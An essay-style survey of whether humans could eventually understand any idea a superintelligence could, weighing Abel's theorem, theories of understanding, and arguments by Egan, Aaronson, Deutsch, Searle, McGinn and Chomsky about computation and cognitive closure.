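# Whether a group of humans could understand anything given enough time, and how that differs from claims about superintelligent reasoning

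## What is being claimed, and what "understand" can mean

Philosophers, physicists and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether some ideas are permanently beyond human understanding. A common view is that people could understand any idea given enough time. This view rests on the everyday observation that people who cannot follow a point of tax law or quantum physics have usually never studied the subject. If such a person had a salary, patient teachers and twenty years to do nothing but study, it would be hard to name a topic she still couldn't understand. It would be even harder to name one that a whole research community couldn't understand after centuries of work.

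That difficulty is weaker evidence than it seems, because people looking for examples are unlikely to think of an idea that no human could form. Doubters also point out that no amount of teaching would get a chimpanzee to understand what a proof is, and that nothing guarantees human minds are the most capable possible. Defenders of the common view reply that language and mathematics took humans past a threshold, beyond which minds differ only in speed and capacity.

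Much of the current interest in this question comes from the prospect of a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. If someone built one, people would want to know whether they could follow its reasoning. Arguments about this often treat three independent claims as one.

### Three claims and how they relate

The given-time claim is that humans, given enough time, could understand any idea that any other mind can. The human-limit claim is that there are ideas no group of humans could work out, however long it had. The outrunning claim is that a superintelligence would reach ideas faster than humans could follow, whether or not humans could eventually understand them.

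Even if the human-limit claim is false and humans can understand any idea given enough time, the outrunning claim can still be true. Suppose a superintelligence produces one new idea a day and a human community needs a year to absorb each. After a year the community has absorbed one idea and 364 are waiting. After a decade more than 3,600 are waiting. The community could understand any one of them, but it keeps falling further behind. Dividing the ideas among many teams would help only to the extent that the ideas do not build on one another.

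The human-limit claim does not show that a superintelligence would do any better, because an idea that humans cannot understand might be beyond every mind. There is a parallel in the history of algebra. *Abel's Theorem in Problems and Solutions* (Alekseev, 2004) recounts that mathematicians in the sixteenth century found general formulas for equations of the third and fourth degree, whose highest powers are x³ and x⁴. Mathematicians then spent a long time looking for a formula of the same kind for the fifth degree. An observer in 1750 could have taken their failure for a limit of the human mind. But in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists, so a superintelligence could not have found one either. The parallel is loose, since a formula that does not exist is different from a true idea that nobody can reach. Still, it shows that a long human failure may not mean a stronger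 mind would have succeeded.

The given-time claim and the human-limit claim can both be true. Humans might be unable to work out an idea that every other mind also lacks, or they might never be able to come up with an idea and yet understand it once somebody explained it. A person who shows that humans could learn everything a superintelligence had to teach has therefore defended the given-time claim without refuting the human-limit claim. The two claims cannot both be false, however. If the given-time claim is false, some mind can understand an idea that humans never could, and humans could not have worked that idea out either, so the human-limit claim is true.

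### Who, with what, and for how long

The claim that humans could understand anything given enough time has no definite meaning until the speaker says which humans it covers. It could be about a person picked at random, the best living mathematician, a team with fixed members, or a civilisation that lasts for a thousand generations. Unlike the others, a civilisation keeps producing new people, a few of them with rare talents, and stores what they find, but it also has to teach everything again to each generation. A critic who cites a struggling student and a defender who cites the history of science are talking about different humans, so they aren't contradicting each other. Saying that a group understands something is also ambiguous. It may mean that at least one member understands the whole, or only that each part is understood by someone in the group.

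The speaker must also say what aids the humans have. A person with no aids depends on working memory, the small amount of information that someone can hold in mind and work on at once. Most people lose track when they try to multiply 4,738 by 629 in their heads, but find it routine on paper because they can write down the intermediate results. Paper does not enlarge working memory, though. People still take in the page a few items at a time, so they might still be unable to grasp an idea whose parts must all be held in mind together, even with every part written down. They get around this partly by packing many items into one. A mathematician who has learned what a "group" is can think with that single word without recalling the full definition. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about how far this packing can go.

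Computers raise the opposite problem, because they can make the claim too easy. A universal computer is a machine that, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can. No physical device is strictly universal, since each has a finite memory and some programs need more. A cheap phone and a supercomputer differ in speed and storage, but with enough of both they could run the same programs. So could a person with a pencil, a list of instructions and an endless supply of paper, though very slowly. Several defenders of human reach start from this idea, among them the physicist David Deutsch, the novelist Greg Egan and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. But if humans may use any computer they can build, and whatever it works out counts as their own understanding, the claim becomes true by definition as soon as they can build a superintelligence. Allowing changes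 to the brain raises a similar problem. What a person with a hundred times the normal working memory could understand may show little about what human beings can understand.

A patient teacher is a less obvious kind of aid. Learning a theory from a tutor is a different task from discovering it, and the tutor might be a machine that already knows the answer.

The claim also depends on what "enough time" means. It can mean a career, several centuries or the whole remaining life of the universe, and the choice can determine whether a particular problem counts as within human reach. An algebraist of 1600 could not have settled the equation of the fifth degree in a single career, but his successors did so after more than two centuries. If time is finite, a difference in speed can also make a problem permanently unsolvable for the slower reasoner. If a superintelligence needed a tenth of the remaining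 life of the universe to solve some problem, humans working a thousand times more slowly would never solve it, even if they were capable of every step. People who defend the given-time claim usually mean unlimited time, while people who worry about machines usually have years in mind.

### Finding, following, checking and executing

"Understand" can mean coming up with an idea (finding), grasping it when someone explains it (following), confirming that it is right (checking), or carrying out its steps by rule (executing). Abel's theorem is a good example of how these differ.

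Executing asks the least. The sixteenth-century formula for the third degree applies to any equation of the form x³ + px + q = 0, and it gives

x = ∛(−q/2 + √(q²/4 + p³/27)) + ∛(−q/2 − √(q²/4 + p³/27)).

For x³ + 6x = 20, p is 6 and q is −20. The expression under the square root comes to 108, whose root is about 10.392. The cube roots of 20.392 and −0.392 are about 2.732 and −0.732, and they add up to 2, which solves the equation. A clerk with a table of roots could do this without any idea why it works. Hardly anyone means only this by "understand". If they did, the given-time claim would follow almost at once from the fact that a person with pencil and paper can imitate a universal computer.

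Finding a proof, rather than following one, is at the other end. The general formulas for solving equations of degree three and four date from the sixteenth century, but it took more than two hundred years to settle whether one exists for degree five, when Abel proved in 1824 that none does. In 1963–64 the mathematician Vladimir Arnold taught a proof of this theorem to Moscow school pupils in a half-year course. Alekseev, one of the pupils, later turned the lectures into a book of problems. In this example, following a proof was more than four hundred times quicker than finding one.

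That ratio somewhat overstates the gap. Nobody worked on the problem full-time for two centuries. The pupils attended a specialised physics and mathematics school attached to Moscow State University, and Arnold doesn't say how many of them kept up to the end. His proof also differed from Abel's. It used Riemann surfaces, a geometric picture of functions with several values that mathematicians developed only after Abel's death, so the pupils had an easier route to the result as well as a teacher. Poincaré (1902) described the general pattern in *Science and Hypothesis*, where he wrote that beginners in arithmetic have to pass quickly over ground that the founders of the science covered slowly. The gap is still large after these adjustments, and it matters for the outrunning claim, which compares the speed at which a machine finds ideas with the speed at which humans follow them. People might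 still keep up with a machine that found ideas a hundred times faster than they do, if it also explained them well.

Checking falls between executing and following, as the theorem's central calculation illustrates. The calculation starts with all the ways of rearranging a set of objects, called shuffles here. For every pair of shuffles, one does the first, does the second, undoes the first, undoes the second, and records the resulting shuffle. The recorded shuffles, together with everything that combinations of them produce, form a new collection, and one then repeats the procedure on that collection. With four objects, the collection shrinks from 24 shuffles to 12, then to 4, then to the single shuffle that leaves everything in place. With five objects, it shrinks from 120 to 60 and stays at 60 however often one repeats the procedure. A student can confirm these counts and the remaining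 steps of the proof line by line and still not see what any of it has to do with equations.

If the coefficients of an equation change gradually and return to their starting values, the solutions move too and end in the same positions as before, but some may have traded places. Each such change in the coefficients shuffles the solutions. A formula made of arithmetic and root signs can produce only collections of shuffles that shrink to nothing under repeated rounds of the procedure, because each round strips away one layer of root signs and a formula has finitely many layers. The general fifth-degree equation produces all 120 shuffles of its five solutions, and this collection never shrinks to nothing, so no such formula can solve it.

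Mathematicians have long held that checking every step of a proof is not enough to understand it. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, cite two classic statements of this view. Poincaré wrote in 1908 that readers do not feel they have understood a proof as long as its steps seem "engendered by caprice". The group of French mathematicians who published as Nicolas Bourbaki wrote in 1950 that understanding a proof also requires some insight into why its inventor chose this chain of deductions over any other. Hamami and Morris note that philosophers have written far less about understanding proofs than about verifying them. The difference now matters in practice because mathematicians disagree over how much effort to put into proofs that a computer can check (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

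### Grasping an idea well enough to use it

The student who knows only the counts cannot do anything new with the proof. If she is asked about equations of the sixth degree, she has to start again. A student who sees the connection can answer at once, because the shuffles of six objects include all the shuffles of five, so this collection cannot shrink to nothing either. She can also explain why the argument does not apply to the fourth degree. Arnold took the same insight further, concluding that no function that branches the way the fifth-degree solutions do can have a formula in radicals. He also reported that Askold Khovanskii had developed ideas from the course into new results on differential equations that have no explicit solution.

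Many philosophers consider this capacity central to understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with ordinary knowledge, which can come easily and in isolated pieces. A person can know that it is raining by looking, without knowing why. Understanding concerns how things are connected. Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld hold that people who grasp those connections can do things that others cannot, such as draw new inferences and deal with unfamiliar cases. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before and predict how changing one part will affect the rest.

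Alison Hills describes the ability as cognitive control. In her example, somebody may accept, on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand why it is right, he must be able to work with the relation between the two and draw further conclusions from it. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that one must grasp a correct explanation, not just possess it, and that to grasp a property is to be able to recognise instances of it. On both accounts, the student who has only the counts would lack understanding. Both also suggest that an outsider could test for understanding by presenting a case that the explanation did not mention and seeing what the person does with it.

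Some philosophers think these abilities are ordinary. Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, accepts that understanding why something is so involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, but argues that ordinary knowledge requires the same abilities. Kareem Khalifa similarly finds them in normal scientific practice, wherever researchers test explanations and discard the bad ones. If Sullivan and Khalifa are right, there is no separate faculty of understanding that humans might lack. That makes it a little easier to defend the claim that a group of humans could understand anything given enough time, but doesn't establish it, since ordinary abilities can also have limits.

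The test of new cases matters partly because the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern theory of explanation, distrusted the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy people completely. De Regt answered that the feeling is distinct from real understanding, and neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter achieves lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. So if a panel of experts felt enlightened by a superintelligence's lecture, that would show very little, and if they felt baffled, that wouldn't show they had failed to understand it. De Regt's distinction allows for a physicist who uses a theory flawlessly on new problems though it never makes sense to her, and some philosophers who write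 about human limits treat having a correct theory and having it make sense as separate achievements.

People also grasp ideas in different ways. MacTutor's *Poincaré on intuition in mathematics* reproduces an essay in which Poincaré compared Karl Weierstrass and Bernhard Riemann, the two founders of the general theory of functions. He wrote that Weierstrass's books contain no figures, while each of Riemann's conceptions is an image that nobody can forget. Both men understood the subject as well as anyone of their time. We therefore shouldn't require a mental picture before granting that a human has understood something, or take the lack of one as a sign that the human mind has reached its limit.

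Baumberger's *Types of understanding* distinguishes understanding that something is so, understanding why it is so, and understanding a whole subject. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, a person understands a subject to the degree that she can use a theory of it, the theory fits the facts, and she has good grounds for relying on it. How much is enough to say she understands it outright depends on the context. The given-time claim is easy to defend if a rough working acquaintance with a subject is enough. But Duncan Pritchard argues that merely knowing the cause of something falls short of understanding why it happens. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause, but she still has to grasp how it produces them.

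Philosophers disagree about whether a teacher can pass on understanding by telling. Myles Burnyeat held that telling does not pass on understanding in the way that it passes on knowledge. A traveller can learn the time of the next train by hearing it, but a class can hear a correct account of diabetes and not understand it as the teacher does. Linda Zagzebski adds that people can only gain understanding first-hand, and Hills argues that skills in general are hard or impossible to transmit. Stephen Grimm disagrees. A friend who arrives late and says "traffic" has passed on his understanding of the delay in one word. Grimm thinks understanding can be passed on much as knowledge can, provided the listener has the right conceptual scaffolding. The two sides are closer than they look, because "traffic" explains the delay only to a listener who has spent years learning about roads and appointments,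 and acquiring that background is most of the work.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) imagined people of the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would lack the scaffolding of facts needed to see why it works. The example shows, as Yudkowsky intended, that an agent can win by means that its opponents could not have invented and would not understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. This supports the outrunning claim, since the agent might act before its opponents had time to learn. It does not support the human-limit claim, because the people of the eleventh century had the same kind of brain as the engineers who built the first air conditioners.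 With a few years of lessons in pressure, heat and electricity, some of them could have followed the design and perhaps improved it.

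## The view that humans can understand anything, given time

The main argument that humans can understand anything, given time, is based on an analogy with computers. A slow computer with enough memory can run every program that a fast one can, and defenders of this view think minds are alike in the same way. They argue that once a mind can reason abstractly, more power makes it faster but doesn't let it understand ideas that a slower mind never could.

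### From computers to minds

In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), Egan said he thought there was a limit to how far scientific discoveries could continue to make humans look less special, as they have since Copernicus, because humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He compared two of his computers, an Amiga 500 from 1988 and an iMac from 2008. If he was willing to swap floppy disks all day, the Amiga could do anything the iMac could except respond to outside events in real time. He suspected that something similar is true of minds. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster and have more facts to hand, but they would use the same basic tools of thought. Given "enough patience, and a very large notebook", humans could come to grips with whatever the aliens told them.

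In this example the aliens do the explaining, so Egan is defending the human ability to follow ideas, not to find them. He also makes an exception for real time, so his view is compatible with the claim that superintelligent reasoning could outrun ours. An Amiga that took a week to do one second of the iMac's work would get the right answer, but too slowly to steer a car.

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Scott Aaronson explained why there might be a threshold. He objected to the idea that future AIs will be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to dogs or snails, comparing it to expecting computers that are as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and nothing to write on. A turnstile is a simple example with two states, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. No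 finite automaton can do the easy task of checking whether every opening bracket in a formula has a closing partner, because each has too few states to keep count once the brackets are nested deeply enough. Adding more states only increases the depth at which it fails.

A Turing machine also has an unlimited paper tape to write on, so it can keep count however deeply the brackets are nested. Nobody has found a way to build a more powerful machine that can solve problems a Turing machine cannot. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can.

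Universal machines can also imitate one another. To imitate a faster machine, a slower one writes down the faster machine's current state, looks up what it would do next, records the result and repeats. If each step takes a thousand steps of looking up and writing, the slower machine reaches the same answer later. Aaronson concluded that a human who thought ten thousand times faster would be impressive, but that ordinary humans could still understand a history made by such minds if they played it "in extreme slow motion".

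### A slowdown factor for every AI

Aaronson later turned this into a conjecture that for every AI that could physically exist, there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times slower. He added that k might be something like 10²⁰, in which case a human would need about three trillion years to follow one second of the AI's thinking.

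The conjecture gives each AI its own k and sets no maximum across all AIs, so an AI's k could keep growing as it improved itself without making the conjecture false. Aaronson saw no mathematical barrier to such self-improvement. In a comment on his blog post *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic* (2012), he wrote that he knew of no fundamental physical reason why an AI couldn't keep upgrading its hardware towards the physical limits on storing and processing information, long after it had left humans "in the dust". He therefore accepted that machines might surpass humans, but doubted that they would be incomprehensible.

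Slowing an AI down makes up for its speed, but not for how much it holds in mind at once. If it works with a million related quantities at once, it still does so when it runs slowly. So the conjecture also assumes that a notebook can stand in for working memory. A reader of the Egan interview questioned this, arguing that conscious understanding requires modeling many things simultaneously, which is different from executing a single stream of tasks.

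Minds may differ in insight too. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson described superintelligence as more than memory or calculation speed, and suggested a mind that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He saw little reason to think humans are near the physical limit of intelligence, since the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted the size of the brain, and evolution did not shape it for algebraic number theory. Such a mind is consistent with his conjecture as long as a less insightful mind can eventually follow what a more insightful one finds. But k would then have to cover the time people spend on mistaken approaches and on learning background they lack, as well as the difference in speed.

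### Deutsch's argument

David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, has developed the argument furthest. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided it into two halves, hardware and software.

The hardware half of the argument is that the brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit the programs it can run. Deutsch agreed that these limits matter in practice. He said that people could not solve many cases of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, in the age of the universe. But he thought people could match the speed and memory of any other being. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use it, or the technology behind it, to speed up their own thinking.

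The software half is about whether some concepts are inherently beyond human understanding. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered him in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage reproduced in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. If Rees means that human brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If he means that other beings could understand things that humans couldn't understand with any aid, Deutsch considers this just another way of claiming that the world is not explicable. He compares it to an appeal to the supernatural. He writes that people who accept a realm that only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the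 myth of Persephone, the Greek goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld brought winter.

That comparison is hard to accept as it stands. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, but this doesn't make it supernatural. An idea beyond humans could likewise describe a lawful part of nature, and people might even use machines based on it. Deutsch has a better point about method. Anyone can declare any unsolved problem beyond human understanding, and doing so explains nothing about it. This gives researchers a good reason not to give up, but it doesn't show that they will succeed.

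When Patel asked what could prove him wrong, Deutsch said that no experiment could, because his view is a philosophical theory. He argued that each claim that some problem is insoluble turns out to be a bad explanation. To show that something is impossible, one needs an argument for why it is, such as Abel's proof about fifth-degree equations, rather than a general suspicion that humans can't know everything.

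The halting function is another example. Let h(p) be 1 if the program p eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing's work on computation showed that no program can calculate h(p) correctly for every p. Deutsch said that if the laws of physics contained a function like this, physicists would write f(x) in their equations. They could not work out its values, which would limit their predictions, but they could still understand its properties. Students understand the halting function in this sense, since its definition takes one sentence and the proof that no program can calculate it takes about a page.

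A Scientific American blogger, in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, answered that there is a scientific reason to expect limits. The blogger argued that humans are animals that evolved to reproduce, which doesn't guarantee that they can understand black holes, and that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, although most of them can't make sense of it. The point about evolution makes unlimited understanding only somewhat less likely, because humans can prove theorems about equations even though they didn't evolve to do that either. The point about quantum mechanics depends on whether using a theory without making sense of it counts as understanding it.

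### Brains, implants and animals

In the interview, Deutsch also considered whether aliens might have special hardware for concepts that humans lack. He argued that any such hardware takes in and sends out signals, so it must be a computer, and an artificial device could do the same job. His example was a person born without the part of the brain that makes love possible. A device that sent the right signals and adjusted the right chemicals would let that person feel love.

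This shows at most that people could come to understand an alien concept if the missing part were installed. Many people would say that if humans need an implant to understand an idea, the idea is beyond them. A participant in the online discussion about Deutsch accepted that a gradually enlarged version of himself could come to understand anything, but added that this future self might be unable to explain what it knew to his present self.

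Deutsch's comments on animals show that the hardware half of the argument proves little by itself. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, the ape's hardware is good enough, and the ape fails to understand quantum theory because it has the wrong program. He makes a similar point about a dog stuck in a bush, which shakes itself until it gets free because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse to get out. That concept isn't especially complicated, and evolution could have supplied it if the dog's ancestors had often needed it. A critic can ask how Deutsch knows that humans have no similar gaps.

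Deutsch answered that the human program is of a different kind. Animals run evolved programs, which can be sophisticated enough for a wolf to chase a rabbit through a pattern of trees it has never seen before, but he said that only humans create new explanations. Patel suggested that a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle is creative in a limited way, and that human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch replied that the cat isn't creative at all, because a program for jumping onto branches would also work on door handles.

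Deutsch needs this answer because his theory says that creativity arrived in a single jump. Number systems show how such a jump can happen. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, but with ten digits and a rule about their position, people can write every whole number. If human thought made a similar jump, there would be no partly universal minds between animals and people, and nothing above people except greater speed and memory. In the book, though, Deutsch calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He also allows that there could be other levels of universality, but assumes there are none because he knows of no plausible argument for them.

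### The argument about civilisation

Some people apply the argument to humanity as a whole instead of to individual brains. Humans have built aircraft, launched rockets and talked to people on other continents, which a civilisation of chimpanzees could never do, however long it lasted, unless the chimpanzees evolved greater intelligence. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong asked what useful thing a superintelligence could do that humanity could not do within the expected lifetime of the universe, and couldn't think of one. The contributor expected a superintelligence to think faster, remember more and pursue many lines of thought at once, but thought it would use these advantages to do the same things sooner.

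This version counts a task as possible if anyone in the civilisation can do it, so it doesn't depend on what a struggling student can learn. It also excludes anything that humans could do only by first building an AI with human-level general intelligence, so the claim doesn't become true by definition.

The evidence for this view is still mainly that people can't think of a counterexample, but chimpanzees couldn't have thought of rockets either. The contributor replied that human language seems able to describe any problem, and that people could store a description electronically if it was too long to hold in mind. A critic pointed out that a language may be unable to express some ideas, and said that nobody can even state Fermat's Last Theorem in Pirahã, an Amazonian language. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But people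 can add number words to a language that lacks them, so the example shows a gap in a language at one time rather than a permanent limit. The contributor also conceded that being able to describe a problem doesn't mean being able to solve it.

This claim is stronger than Aaronson's because it limits the time available. If k were 10²⁰, humans would need more than two hundred times the present age of the universe to follow one second of the AI's thinking. That would not affect Aaronson's conjecture, but there could easily be problems that the AI solved in an afternoon and humanity would never have time to solve. Defenders of the civilisation version therefore have to show that k is fairly small, or that humans can usually find a much shorter way to reach the same result.

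### Running a mind and understanding what it understands

The argument from computers can be set out in four steps:

1. A computer with enough time and memory could imitate any mind that can exist.
2. A person with enough time and paper could imitate any computer.
3. So a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of any mind's thinking.
4. A person who can carry out every step of a mind's thinking can understand whatever that mind understands.

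The first two steps depend on the Church–Turing thesis and on the assumption that minds are physical processes that follow computable laws. Most people in this debate accept that assumption, though some philosophers reject it. The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth doesn't follow from any of them, because it goes from executing a computation to understanding it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen disputed this step in reply to Egan. Even if a human had the millions or billions of years needed to emulate a superintelligence by hand, he argued, the human still wouldn't be the one who understood. He compared the human to the man in the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by shape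 and passes out the characters the rules tell him to. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a fluent speaker, but the man doesn't understand any of the messages.

Searle wanted to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many philosophers disagree, and some reply that the man, the rulebook and his notes together form a system that does understand Chinese. Gwern's objection doesn't depend on who is right. If the whole system understands, then a superintelligence emulated on paper would understand its own ideas, but the person moving the pencil would not understand them. Egan said that "we" could come to grips with what the aliens know, but Gwern objects that "we" means a human at the start of the argument and a human plus an emulated alien at the end.

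The man in the room could even pass a test that used new cases, because he could apply the rulebook to any question, but he would fail as soon as somebody took it away. This is one way he differs from Einstein, whom Deutsch quotes as saying that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A participant in the discussion about Deutsch noted that Einstein took the important results from the page back into his own head and could reason further with them. The same participant imagined teaching a kindergartner to perform logical operations on symbols. The child could carry out any computation that way, but wouldn't know why he was doing it or how it related to anything else, and couldn't work out the method again if he forgot it.

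People can also understand procedures that they can't carry out. Another participant mentioned the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers. Each row of its table repeats the operation from the row before, moving from addition to multiplication, then to powers, then to towers of powers. A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and A(5, 5) is far too large to write out in the observable universe. A student who understands the pattern can still explain why the function grows so quickly and prove things about values that nobody will ever calculate.

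Eliezer Yudkowsky saw nothing wrong with Aaronson's conjecture as stated, but worried that the argument behind it might prove too much. A well-trained, very fast and immortal dog could simulate Mathematica, a program that does calculus. If carrying out the steps were enough for understanding, the dog would be able to understand integral calculus. Mathematicians have designed universal machines that need only about two dozen rules, and a trainer could teach the dog each rule as a trick, such as replacing a circle with a square and moving one place to the left. With an endless row of tiles and endless time, the dog could then run any program, including Mathematica, while still knowing nothing about calculus.

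The problem is older than Aaronson's essay. In a 1997 mailing-list exchange, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that any human of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine with enough scrap paper, time and patience. He asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, answered that it would if intelligence meant operations per second, but not if it meant what he called smartness.

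### What humans add to the steps they carry out

The best reply to both objections is that humans also look for explanations of the instructions they carry out, whereas the dog would learn nothing even in a billion years. Someone who spent years running Mathematica by hand might notice that x² always gives x³/3 and that x³ gives x⁴/4. She could guess the general rule, test it on x⁵ and then ask why it works. Eventually she might realise that the program was finding areas under curves, and she would no longer need it for simple cases.

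This reply explains why the dog is a poor model for a human, but it doesn't guarantee that the human will succeed. The patterns in Mathematica are fairly easy to find, partly because humans wrote the program around their own concepts. Someone who emulated a superintelligence might see only trillions of changing numbers, and the pattern that gave them meaning might be too large or too strange for her to notice. The man in the Chinese room might pick up some Chinese from regularities in the messages, but he would have little chance of learning what the words refer to if he never saw anything outside the room.

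The LessWrong user alanf, who defends Deutsch, says the objections fail because Deutsch never equated understanding with universal computation. Deutsch wrote about possible levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, which he would have had no reason to do if every universal computer were automatically a universal explainer. This seems to be a fair reading of the book, but it means that the theorems about computers no longer support the most important part of the argument, which is that the program already running in human brains can produce every explanation. The theorems show only that a brain with enough paper can run any program.

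alanf offers a further argument to fill the gap. If people learn how to write AIs with general intelligence, they will be able to simulate them. If people don't learn how, such AIs won't exist. Either way, speed and memory won't limit what humans can understand, and anyone who believes in a limit has to say what else would cause it. The weakness of this argument is that people can build something without understanding how it works. Engineers already produce AI systems by training them on large amounts of data, and they often can't explain how the resulting system reaches its answers. The argument also doesn't cover minds that humans didn't make, such as Egan's aliens.

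The claim that humans can understand anything, given time, rests mainly on the premise that they can acquire any concept an explanation might require. Deutsch's recent comments on AI help show what this premise involves. In a conversation on 24 September 2025, which SlashGear reported in *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked him about a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He also argued that nobody can test for general intelligence as they would test software. In his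 view, thinking is mainly about choosing what to care about, and science consists of noticing a problem, guessing at explanations, and criticising and testing the guesses.

On this account, the man in the room and the dog don't understand because they never guess or criticise anything. But a mind that does both could still be limited by the concepts it guesses with, as mathematicians were while they looked for a formula that solved fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots. They got past this limit with new kinds of function, as when Charles Hermite solved the general fifth-degree equation in 1858 using elliptic modular functions, which are not built from arithmetic and roots.

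Defenders of the view that humans can understand anything, given time, can point to many cases like this, in which people ran out of ideas and then invented new concepts. These cases show that people can acquire many new concepts, but not that they can acquire every concept any mind could have. Altman's test wouldn't settle the matter either, because the machine has to explain how it reached its theory. A machine that relied on concepts no human could acquire might solve quantum gravity and still fail to convince Deutsch.

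## The view that some ideas are closed to human minds

Some philosophers think that the way a mind forms concepts permanently limits what it can understand, and that human minds are limited in this way too. On the strongest version of this view, a mind with no means of forming a certain concept couldn't gain it by thinking faster or storing more information.

Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), called this condition cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or understand that theory. Monkeys, for instance, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

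A mind that can't grasp an explanation may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagined a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume believed human minds do. Such a mind could observe that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and could wonder why. It would never find out, because the explanation involves molecules, which it can't perceive and so can't think about. Humans are evidently not limited in this way. But McGinn argued that human minds must also work on some set of principles, and that nothing guarantees those principles allow people to solve every problem they can recognise.

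An idea is closed to human minds only if the limits of those minds keep people from understanding it. Most ignorance has other causes. Sometimes people lack the time or interest to learn something. In other cases the obstacle would stop any mind, since none could observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe or predict a truly random event with certainty. The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which humans could solve in principle, from mysteries, which they could not. How parents pass traits to their children was a problem in this sense even before the structure of DNA was discovered, because humans were capable of working it out.

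### An organ with a fixed scope

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that any believable psychology will imply that human minds are bounded. Michael Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, set out his argument roughly like this:

1. The human mind has a built-in structure.
2. Any built-in structure restricts the thoughts a mind can have.
3. A mind that can have only some thoughts must miss some important truths about the world.
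4. So there are important truths that humans cannot think.

Fodor defended the claim about structure by pointing out that things without relevant structure, such as bricks, don't learn anything. He also believed that all simple concepts are innate and that people form new concepts only by combining them. If so, everyone is born with a fixed stock of simple concepts, and Fodor saw no guarantee that it includes the ones a true science needs. Vlerick finds this hard to believe, since Aristotle would have needed to be born with the simple concepts that make up "proton" and "computer".

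Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, compared the mind to the body. The genes that enable an embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Rats never learn a maze that depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. Humans can't navigate like ants and bees, except sometimes with sophisticated instruments. Chomsky therefore thinks a mystery is always a mystery for some species. He considers it a truism, at least for anyone who accepts modern biology, that some things are mysteries for humans, and he names Deutsch's book as a recent example of people rejecting this. In The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, the linguist Andrea Moro told Chomsky that humans might never understand their ordinary ability to say new things that fit a situation but aren't caused by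 it.

A fixed structure can have a very general use, so the comparison with limbs doesn't settle the matter. A universal computer has a fixed design and can still run any program, and Deutsch thinks human minds are general in a similar way. Chomsky could answer that an ability can be unlimited without covering everything. English speakers can produce endlessly many new sentences, yet on his theory no human child could pick up certain possible languages, because their grammar is of the wrong type.

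Vlerick mainly objects to the claim that a restricted mind must miss some truths. He accepts that humans can't form every possible representation of the world, but distinguishes a representation from the thing it represents. Suppose one creature locates a point by two coordinates, while another divides space into squares and those into smaller squares. The second creature might be unable to think in coordinates, but it can pick out the same point just as precisely. Likewise, humans might be unable to think as an alien scientist does but still be able to represent everything the alien can.

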